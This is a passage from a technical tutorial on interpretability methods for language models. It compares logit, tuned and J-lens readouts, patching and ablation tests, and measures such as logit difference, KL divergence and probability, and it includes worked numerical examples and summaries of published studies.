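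Gurnee and colleagues describe the trade-off between their lens, which gives a ranked list of tokens, and methods that produce free text. Free text can express relations and multi-word concepts, which a ranked list can't. But it takes much more compute per reading, and the model may generate a plausible description that has no basis in the vector. Noise is also harder to recognise in a fluent sentence than in a list of fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

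| Method | What it assumes | What it is fitted to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Layer $\ell$ uses the final layer's coordinates, and the later layers add nothing that matters | Nothing | What would the output be if the model stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer can translate to the final layer | The model's final distribution | Which next token can we predict from this layer? |
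| J-lens | Average small-change effects carry over to the whole vector | Nothing; it averages derivatives over ordinary text | Which tokens does this vector tend to promote, now or later? |
| J++-lens | As for the J-lens, with some kinds of position more informative than others | Questions with known intermediate steps | The same as the J-lens, with less noise |
| Patchscopes | The model can interpret the vector in a different prompt | Nothing, but the analyst chooses prompt, layer and scale | How does the model describe this vector? |

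## What shifts from layer to layer show, and whether the model uses them

Once an analyst has chosen a lens, they can plot a single token's rank or probability across the layers at one position. This curve is the token's trajectory. Analysts look for the layer where the token first becomes the top token, the layer from which it stays on top, and any layer where another token overtakes it. Suppose the top tokens over eight layers are "the", "the", "Lyon", "Paris", "Paris", "Lyon", "Paris", "Paris". "Paris" first becomes the top token at layer 4, "Lyon" overtakes it at layer 6, and "Paris" stays on top from layer 7.

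One noisy readout can make the first lead look too early or the final lead look too late, so it's worth recording both. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) recorded both in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and found similar patterns with either measure.

### Early guesses that later layers replace

Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to record the top token at every layer of four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They conclude that models start from a statistical guess and refine it as later layers use more of the context.

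The lens could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose an early vector held no information about the next token. The best the tuned lens could then do is give the same distribution $q$ on every prompt. Its training minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final distributions $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and the constant $q$ that achieves this is their mean:

$$\arg\min_q \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

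The top token of that mean is something like "the" or a comma. So a trained lens will show frequent words in the early layers whether the model is predicting them or has not yet begun to predict anything.

Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias and found that, at each layer, it gives frequent tokens about the same probability as the model's final output does. But the constant $q$ above would pass that test too. They also retrained the lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early-layer readouts. This is stronger evidence against bias in the lens, although the lens may still have learned the token's frequency from positions where the model gave it some probability but finally preferred another token. The safer conclusion is that the early layers carry little information about the next token, and that at least some of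 the guessing happens in the lens.

Their results on the order in which words appear are more convincing. Determiners first reached the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A preference for frequent words could explain that gap, but not the results for facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The first token determines which answer the model is giving, and the rest are easier to predict from it.

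### Correct answers that appear and then disappear

Some trajectories rise towards the right answer and then fall. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing misleading examples and read the layers with the logit lens. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined, according to the summary by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*

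The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes a related failure on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and LLaMA3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors, recovered the correct count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words it had never seen.

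The researchers then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP moved about 4% of the probability away from the correct answer, the final layer's attention heads 9%, and the final MLP 8%. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for nearly all the effect, at about 7.5%.

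The plot includes only prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer whatever the mechanism. The selection doesn't determine where the gap opens, so it is informative that the gap is concentrated in the last two layers. The evidence that the model had the right count comes from the probe, not, as in the Halawi result, from a middle layer where the lens ranked the correct answer first. The probe also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word, so some of the failure may come from information that never fully reached the position where the model needed it.

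A late fall in the readout may also be partly due to the prompt's format. Curth and colleagues tested models on short family stories. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model should complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". On stories that chain ten relationships, the logit lens on Phi-4-Reasoning was up to 50% accurate at intermediate layers but only 10% accurate at the final layer. The final top token was often a run of underscores, like the blank on a worksheet. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they did not use the chat format from the model's later training.

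In almost all the models they tested, the last layers also shifted some probability from family words in general to a wider range of tokens, perhaps to make the model less overconfident. So before concluding that a model had the answer and suppressed it, we should look at which tokens gained the probability.

The apparent amount of suppression depends somewhat on the lens. On Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that the J-lens detected suppressed content in more prompts than the logit lens did at every depth. The largest gap was 25 prompts to 21. These higher counts don't necessarily mean the J-lens is more accurate.

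### A detour through another language or script

In multilingual models, the intermediate readout can be in a different language or script from both the input and the output. *The Latin Substrate* describes Llama-2-13B transliterating the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the word in Latin letters, before Devanagari characters replaced them.

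To measure this more widely, the researchers counted the generation steps in Llama-3.1-8B at which a romanised piece of the word ranked top with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts: Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek. Earlier work by Wendler and colleagues found English in the middle layers when models processed other languages. The intermediate language isn't always English, because Zhong and colleagues found that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

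Part of this could come from the vocabulary. Newer Llama tokenizers split Devanagari characters into fragments, so the lens may have no single token to show, while groups of Latin letters have their own tokens. It would still be odd if vocabulary bias alone produced the letters of the right word.

The study also found a few attention heads in the later layers that affect the choice of script. When the researchers copied the outputs of five of these heads from a run in Devanagari into a run in romanised Hindi, the model switched to Devanagari in 36% of cases if they patched only the first generated token, and in all cases if they kept patching. Patching five randomly chosen heads had no such effect. This is good evidence that the heads help select the script, but the experiment never altered the romanised form, so it doesn't show whether the model needs that form to reach the answer.

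An example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to showing whether the model uses an intermediate word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" inside the model, its answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is only one example, but the researchers changed the intermediate word itself.

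### Trajectories differ between models

It is tempting to find a pattern in one model and build a method on it. In 2024, Chuang and colleagues did this with DoLa, which tries to make models more factual by contrasting layers. They assumed that true answers gain probability mainly in the later layers. DoLa compares the final distribution $q_L$ with the distribution $q_P$ from whichever earlier layer differs most from it, and scores each reasonably likely token by

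$$\ln\frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}.$$

Suppose the final layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the right answer 0.30. If an earlier layer gave them 0.20 and 0.01, the ratios of final to earlier probability are 2 and 30, and DoLa picks the right answer. If the earlier layer gave each of them 0.0001, the ratios are 4,000 and 3,000, and DoLa picks the wrong answer.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models. The original DoLa paper had covered only the Llama 1 family. The table shows some of their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which the model must pick the true continuation of a news text.

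| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy, without → with DoLa | FACTOR accuracy, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

These are the best results from a search over DoLa's settings, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Part of the original gain also came from an error in the first evaluation, which left out a softmax. Restoring it reduced the improvement for Llama 7B on another TruthfulQA score from 0.23 to 0.11.

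Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption about gradual change. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and began to spike at the same layer, as in the second numerical example above. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plots include Llama 7B, which DoLa did improve. But it shows why a method that depends on the shape of a trajectory needs testing on each new model.

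Researchers also disagree about whether harder problems take more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign of this when they compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions with different numbers of steps. Curth and colleagues found some evidence for it in Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and two 7B Qwen models, where the readout began to improve several layers earlier on short family stories than on long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The family task is the cleaner comparison, since it varies only the length of the chain and has one-token answers. The measurements are also shaky. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) lists some instability in its own logit-lens measures as a limitation.

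### Decodable, aligned with the output, or used

Saying that a model "knows" something at layer 20 can mean at least three things. The information may be decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the vector. It may be aligned with the output, meaning that it lies along the directions that raise the logit of the relevant word. Or the model may use it, meaning that the answer would change if the information were different.

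Information that a classifier can read from a layer may have almost no effect on the logits computed from that layer. Suppose the layer's output is a vector of three numbers, and every row of the unembedding has zero as its third entry. A classifier can read the third number perfectly, but that number affects the logits only slightly, through the normalisation. Later layers may still use it, because they have their own weights and may read directions that the unembedding ignores.

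In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal activations of six models to predict whether the model's answer to a factual question was correct. Accuracy was about 75%, but the improvement over always guessing the more common outcome varied by model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, features from the logit lens gave 75%, against a baseline of 57%. For Llama 3 8B, they gave 78%, against 70%. Such a classifier could help flag doubtful answers, but the experiment did not test whether the model itself uses the signal.

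Gurnee and colleagues separated alignment from use directly. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task:

- naming the language
- answering a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it
- continuing the passage
- spotting whether the passage switches language partway through

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. When the researchers replaced it with "French" inside the model, the answers to the first two tasks changed to match, for example from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model kept writing fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. They repeated this with eight passages and got nearly the same result each time.

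A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't display, so an empty readout is not evidence that the information is missing. In a passage with lines of roughly equal width, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared in the readout, and changing them changed the answer.

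### Testing whether the model relies on a readout

To find out whether a model uses something, we have to change it and watch the output. The simplest test is ablation, which removes a direction from the stream. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the vector becomes

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u,$$

and the model runs on from there. A drop in performance suggests that the direction mattered, but the damage may have nothing to do with the concept. The study of Minerva-7B found that erasing the direction for a false claim made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* accordingly recommends the J-lens more for reading a model than for intervening on it.

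Patching replaces a vector with the corresponding one from another run, so the new vector is at least one that the model really produces. Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a family story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at a single layer and position. They measured how far this brought back the original answer. With $D$ for the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery is

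$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}.$$

If $D$ is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 2.5 after patching, the recovery is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Restoring the vector at the changed word works until later positions have received its information, and restoring the vector at the end of the prompt works only after the information has reached that position. The experiment therefore shows, without a lens, when information moves between positions.

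Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a trajectory that the tuned lens showed on multiple-choice questions. The letters A to D rose to the top of the readout by the middle layers, and the choice between them came later. They took vectors from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative and inserted them into a multiple-choice prompt. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after an insertion at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The switch happened at about the depth that the lens had indicated. This supports the timing in the readout, but patching replaces the whole vector, so it cannot identify which part mattered.

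Swapping J-lens coordinates is more selective. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens directions for two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. The coordinates of the stream along these directions are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The intervention exchanges the two coordinates and leaves everything else alone:

$$h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

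If the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

This swap changed the answer from "8" to "6" on the question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time using a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are large effects, because a random word from the same category would almost never produce that particular answer by accident.

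Swapping intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it likely that the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", and the swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Another test applied different questions to the same country, month, animal or number, and the swap gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The swap worked most reliably for countries and least reliably for number words, and it failed most often where the original word had been weak in the stream. A failed swap may therefore mean that the J-lens direction is a poor match for the model's own representation, rather than that the model doesn't use the concept.

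Every intervention of this kind needs a control that disturbs the model equally without changing the information of interest. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) got a clear result with such a control in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, though they studied tiny transformers that run the same three layers repeatedly, not ordinary language models. These models follow a chain of relations, one per pass. When the researchers replaced the vector of the next relation with the vector it would have after use, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding a single direction brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%.

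The model adds the input tokens again on every pass, so the relation itself was available throughout. The replacement removed a marker showing that the relation had yet to be processed. Information can therefore be present in a state, and even easy to decode from it, without the next step using it.

### Why a direct readout can mislead about cause

Splitting the final logit of "Paris" into contributions, as in the first worked example, gives each component's direct effect. A component's total effect also includes everything that later layers do differently because of it. For a component with output $c$ at layer $\ell$, and with $u$ for the unembedding row of "Paris" minus that of "London", the effect on the logit difference is

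$$\Delta = u\cdot c + \sum_{k>\ell} u\cdot\big(F_k - F_k^{\text{without } c}\big),$$

if we hold the final normalisation's scale fixed. Here $F_k$ is the output of layer $k$ in the normal run, and $F_k^{\text{without } c}$ is its output when the component is missing. A direct readout reports only $u\cdot c$.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference and a later layer responds by subtracting 1.5. The direct readout is 2, but because of this erasure, the component changes the answer by only 0.5. Compensation can give the same total effect. Suppose the component still adds 2, but the later layer normally adds 1 and adds 2.5 if the component is missing. Ablating the component lowers the logit difference by 0.5 in both cases, so we can't tell from a small effect whether the model routinely cancels the component or has a backup for it. A component can also have a large total effect with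 no direct effect. For example, a layer that writes "spider" may add nothing to the logit of "8", although the answer depends on that layer.

Csordás and colleagues found signs of extensive erasure in Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it adds to. A negative value means the output points against the stream and removes some of what is there. The values were briefly positive near the bottom, then mostly negative through the rest of the first half. They turned positive around the middle, and later layers mainly strengthened what the stream already contained. If a layer removes one feature and writes a new one at right angles to the stream, the measure detects only the removal.

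They also skipped one layer at a time on ten mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Those outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though skipping it affected the prediction just as much. If that holds more generally, the sum in the formula above is small for late layers, so a direct readout of a layer's output is a reasonable guide to its effect for late layers but a poor one for early layers.

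Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter has removed or left unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it, then split this average into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

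Most of the 28% came from later layers that used the remainder to write the concept back into the J-lens directions. When they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values through the rest of the run, the figure fell to 6%. An ablation at a single layer can fail for the same reason, so a null result is more informative if the experimenter keeps the direction out at every later layer and position.

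The character-counting result is less exposed to this problem than most. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the final MLP, so no later layer can undo its effect on the correct answer. The second-to-last MLP is followed by a whole layer, so the 4% measured for it could be larger or smaller once that layer's response is included.

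## Measuring the size of a shift

The experiments described so far report their effects in different units. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used percentage points of probability, Curth and colleagues used a fraction of a logit difference, and Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the top answer changed. All three units are legitimate, but the same change inside a model can look large in one and negligible in another.

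### From a logit to a probability

Suppose a layer raises one token's logit $z$ by $d$ and leaves all other logits alone. Let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. The token's probability was

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z}+R},\qquad\text{and it becomes}\qquad p' = \frac{e^{z+d}}{e^{z+d}+R}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by $e^{z}+R$ gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{d}}{1-p+p\,e^{d}},$$

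because $e^z/(e^z+R)$ is $p$ and $R/(e^z+R)$ is $1-p$. The new odds, $p'/(1-p')$, are $e^d$ times the old ones. The log-odds therefore rise by exactly $d$, whatever $p$ was. The table shows the effect of $d = 2$ from four starting points.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 2 |
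| 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.9 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 38 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 |

For a small $d$, the gain in probability is about $p(1-p)\,d$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

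They consider logits the more natural unit for studying a transformer's components. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which adds some amount to a logit difference. If a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, its effect on that name's probability still depends on what the other components have added.

That argument is about mechanism, but someone interested in the output may reasonably prefer probabilities. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million gains 4.6 in log-odds, but the model will still almost never produce it. A change in log-odds is therefore more useful when reported with the starting probability.

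### Seven measures compared

The log-probability, $\ln p$, joins the six measures from the first section.

| Measure | What changes it | What leaves it unchanged, or nearly so | Where it saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Logit changes while $p$ is in the middle range | Logit changes while $p$ is near 0 or 1 | At both ends |
| Log-probability | Relative changes in $p$ | Logit changes once $p$ is near 1 | Near $p=1$ |
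| Log-odds | The token's share against all others together | Probability moving among the other tokens | Nowhere |
| Logit difference | The balance between two chosen tokens | Anything that moves both logits equally, or only a third token | Nowhere |
| Rank | One token overtaking another | Changes in the margin between tokens | At rank 1 |
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread | Tokens trading places | Near 0, and near the maximum |
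| KL divergence | Any change in the distribution | Changes among tokens that are very unlikely in both distributions | When both distributions are nearly certain of the same token |

The logit difference is the only one of these that is a linear function of the normalised vector. With $n$ for that vector and $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the unembedding rows of two answers,

$$\ln p(a) - \ln p(b) = n\cdot u_a - n\cdot u_b = n\cdot(u_a-u_b),$$

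because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use this to compare open models with closed ones. A user who receives only the log-probabilities of a few top tokens can't recover the logits, but can compute their differences exactly. (They call this difference the log-odds. It equals the log-odds as defined here only when the two answers share all the probability.)

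The subtraction also removes effects common to both answers. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". An attention head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount makes "Mary" more probable but leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose the right one, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count its exclusion as an advantage of the logit difference.

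However, the logit difference can also rise because an intervention has broken the model. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.5 on the original prompt and −4.5 on an altered prompt, where "Mary" has a probability of 0.01 and "John" 0.90. If inserting a vector during the run on the altered prompt makes all 50,000 tokens equally likely, the difference becomes 0. The recovery formula from the previous section gives 0.5, although the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 0.01 to 0.00002.

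Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. *Test, then Route* (2026), a patching study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a change of answer only if the two candidate answers together still have a probability of at least 0.30.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often compare the chosen answer's logit with an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the mean of all four options, because a component can help the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits.

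The character-counting study subtracts the mean logit of the two most probable wrong answers from the logit of the correct count. This measure can be positive even when a wrong answer has the highest logit, so a positive result doesn't always mean, as the study assumes, that the model favours the correct count over the alternatives. For example, if the correct count has a logit of 3 and the wrong ones have logits of 4 and 0, the measure is 3 − 2 = 1, but the model still answers wrongly. It therefore makes sense to record the top token as well, as the verbal-confidence study does.

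Ranks and accuracy have the opposite weakness, since they depend on where a threshold is. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit of "Mary". If overtaking "John" takes 9.5, removing any one component changes the answer, so each looks decisive. If it takes only 8.5, removing any one changes nothing, so none seems to matter. Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. Far down the list, where thousands of tokens may have similar logits, a small rise in a token's logit can move it up thousands of places.

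### When the whole distribution changes

Entropy and KL divergence don't require choosing a target token, but they don't show whether a change is relevant to the question. If "Paris" and "London" swap probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the answer changes but the entropy stays the same. KL divergence does detect the swap, but its size is generally a poor guide to whether the answer has changed.

Let "Paris" have a probability of 0.40 at one layer, with the other 0.60 spread thinly over hundreds of tokens. A later layer raises "Paris" to 0.99 and shrinks the others in proportion. With the earlier distribution as the reference, the KL divergence is

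$$0.40\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.99} + 0.60\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.01} = 2.09.$$

That is a large value, yet "Paris" is the top token at both layers. (With the later distribution as the reference, the result is 0.86, so anyone reporting a KL divergence should say which distribution was the reference.)

Now suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 and exchange them. The top token changes, but the KL divergence is only

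$$0.002\,\ln\frac{0.501}{0.499} = 0.000008.$$

KL divergence also shrinks when the model is already nearly certain. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves that if no logit moves by more than $c$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \le e^{2c}\,\big(1-\max_v p(v)\big),$$

where $p$ is the reference distribution. If the top token has a probability of 0.9999 and no logit moves by more than 1, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.0007, even though the logit difference between two tokens may have changed by as much as 2. A small KL divergence on an easy prompt is therefore weak evidence that little changed inside the model.

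### How the final normalisation changes the logits

A logit depends on the length of the whole vector as well as on the part of it that points towards the token. Take RMS normalisation, absorb its learned factors into the unembedding, and write $v = u_a - u_b$ for the direction that separates two answers. For a stream vector $h$ with $m$ entries, the logit difference is

$$g = \sqrt{m}\;\frac{h\cdot v}{\|h\|}.$$

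Suppose a layer adds a vector $w$ that is as long as $h$ and at right angles to it. Suppose also that $w$ has a dot product of zero with both answers' unembedding rows, so that on its own it would add nothing to either logit. Then $h\cdot v$ stays the same, but by Pythagoras's theorem the length of the stream grows from $\|h\|$ to $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$. The logit difference becomes

$$g' = \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

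A gap of 6 falls to 4.24, and the odds between the two answers fall from about 403 to 1 to about 70 to 1, even though the layer has removed nothing about the answer from the stream. If $w$ is also at right angles to every other token's row, all the logits shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and the distribution becomes flatter.

Chlenski and colleagues split any change from $h$ to $h'$ into two parts. Writing $f(h)$ for the root mean square, we can put their formula as

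$$\frac{h'}{f(h')} - \frac{h}{f(h)} = \underbrace{\frac{h'-h}{f(h)}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{h'\left(\frac{1}{f(h')}-\frac{1}{f(h)}\right)}_{\text{rescaling}}.$$

In the example, the direct part contributes 0 to the gap and the rescaling part contributes −1.76. Researchers tested how much rescaling matters in practice by deleting sentences from the prompts of yes-or-no reading questions and measuring how the gap between the two answers changed. In Llama and Qwen models, the rescaling part was 6.0–16.2% as large as the direct part. The two parts had opposite signs in about half of the cases, so rescaling is unlikely to bias the results in one direction.

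Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found a much larger discrepancy for single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in two ways. The first subtracts the head's output from the final stream and normalises again, while the second keeps the original scale, as in the breakdown of the "Paris" logit in the first worked example. Over 1,000 sequences, the two estimates differed by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

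These results don't necessarily conflict. Rescaling changes a single logit in proportion to its whole value, including any part that all tokens share. That shared part cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Baroni and colleagues also removed individual heads, while Chlenski and colleagues changed the prompt.

To confirm the source of the error, Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor in each normalisation with a constant, one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. The two estimates then agreed exactly, because the scale could no longer change. So it is safer to recompute the normalisation when estimating what a single component adds, at least in models like GPT-2.

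Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through this rescaling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These neurons are in the final MLP and have large output weights, but they write along directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The researchers set each neuron to its average value twice, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed made little difference to the effect on the model's loss (its prediction error) for randomly chosen neurons, but for entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

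They also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy, which makes the copy easy to predict. While the model processed the copy, they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average value on the original passage. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Such neurons have little effect on which token ranks first, so an analyst who looked only at ranks would miss most of what they do. Looking only at entropy might suggest that the model had found new evidence for its answer, when only its confidence had changed.

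### Comparing logits between layers

The logit lens applies the final normalisation at every layer, so the vector always has the same length when it reaches the unembedding. The gap is then

$$g = \sqrt{m}\,\|v\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the stream and the answer direction. Since $m$ and $v$ are the same at every layer, the lens shows how large a share of the stream lies along that direction, not how much of the answer the stream contains in absolute terms.

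The toy model from the first section shows the difference. The direction for "Paris" minus "London" is (−1, 2), and the stream passes through (7, 1), (5, 5) and (2, 14).

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h\cdot v$ before normalisation | −5 | 5 | 26 |
| Root mean square of the stream | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Logit difference in the readout | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Between layers 2 and 3, the amount along the answer direction grows more than fivefold, but the logit difference grows only 2.6-fold because the stream's root mean square doubles. If layer 3 had doubled the root mean square without adding anything along the answer direction, the logit difference would have fallen to 0.5, and the trajectory would have looked like suppression.

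A change in raw logits from one layer to the next therefore doesn't establish that a layer added or removed evidence for an answer. It's better to record $h\cdot v$ and the length of $h$ alongside the logits. With RMS normalisation, rescaling can't change the order of the tokens or reverse the sign of a logit difference, so if either changes, the stream's direction has changed.

Comparisons between positions have the same problem. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, and is typically nearly ten times as long as other tokens' vectors. The same small addition to the stream would move the logits about one-seventh as much at a length of 3,600 as at 500.

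When an analyst applies the lens to a difference between two vectors, the resulting list of tokens and probabilities alone cannot show how large the difference was. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) normalises such differences before the unembedding, so a difference ten times as long gives almost exactly the same list.

### Evidence from patching experiments

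Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of measure changes the conclusions of real experiments. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then ran the model on a prompt about another subject, such as the Colosseum, and replaced its MLP outputs with those from the first run, five neighbouring layers at a time. Meng and colleagues had earlier suggested that the model retrieves facts at the last token of the subject's name.

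The total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When the researchers instead disturbed the subject with random noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more. In each case, both measures came from the same model and the same interventions. The evidence that the last subject token has a special role is therefore weaker than it looks from the probabilities alone.

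Zhang and Nanda's second experiment shows more clearly how probability can fail. Wang and colleagues had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the correct name less likely in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer, and then restored one head at a time from the original run. Restoring either of the two heads should make "Mary" less likely.

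But "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 on the changed prompt, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

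They then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which cut the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. They now missed both heads when they measured probability, but still found them with the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, consider KL divergence a reasonable alternative, and generally advise against probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one sentence, "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", while patching different layers of GPT-2 Medium. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability. The log-probability hardly changes after that. The rank jumps around layer 15, where the correct answer overtakes the last competing tokens, and barely changes elsewhere. Someone looking for the layer that matters might choose 15 from the rank and 17 from the probability, while the logit difference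 rises more gradually.

This example covers only one sentence, but its pattern matches what the formulas predict. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several measures, since this takes little computation compared with running the model. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. They expect the choice of measure to matter less for confirming an explanation than for finding important components.

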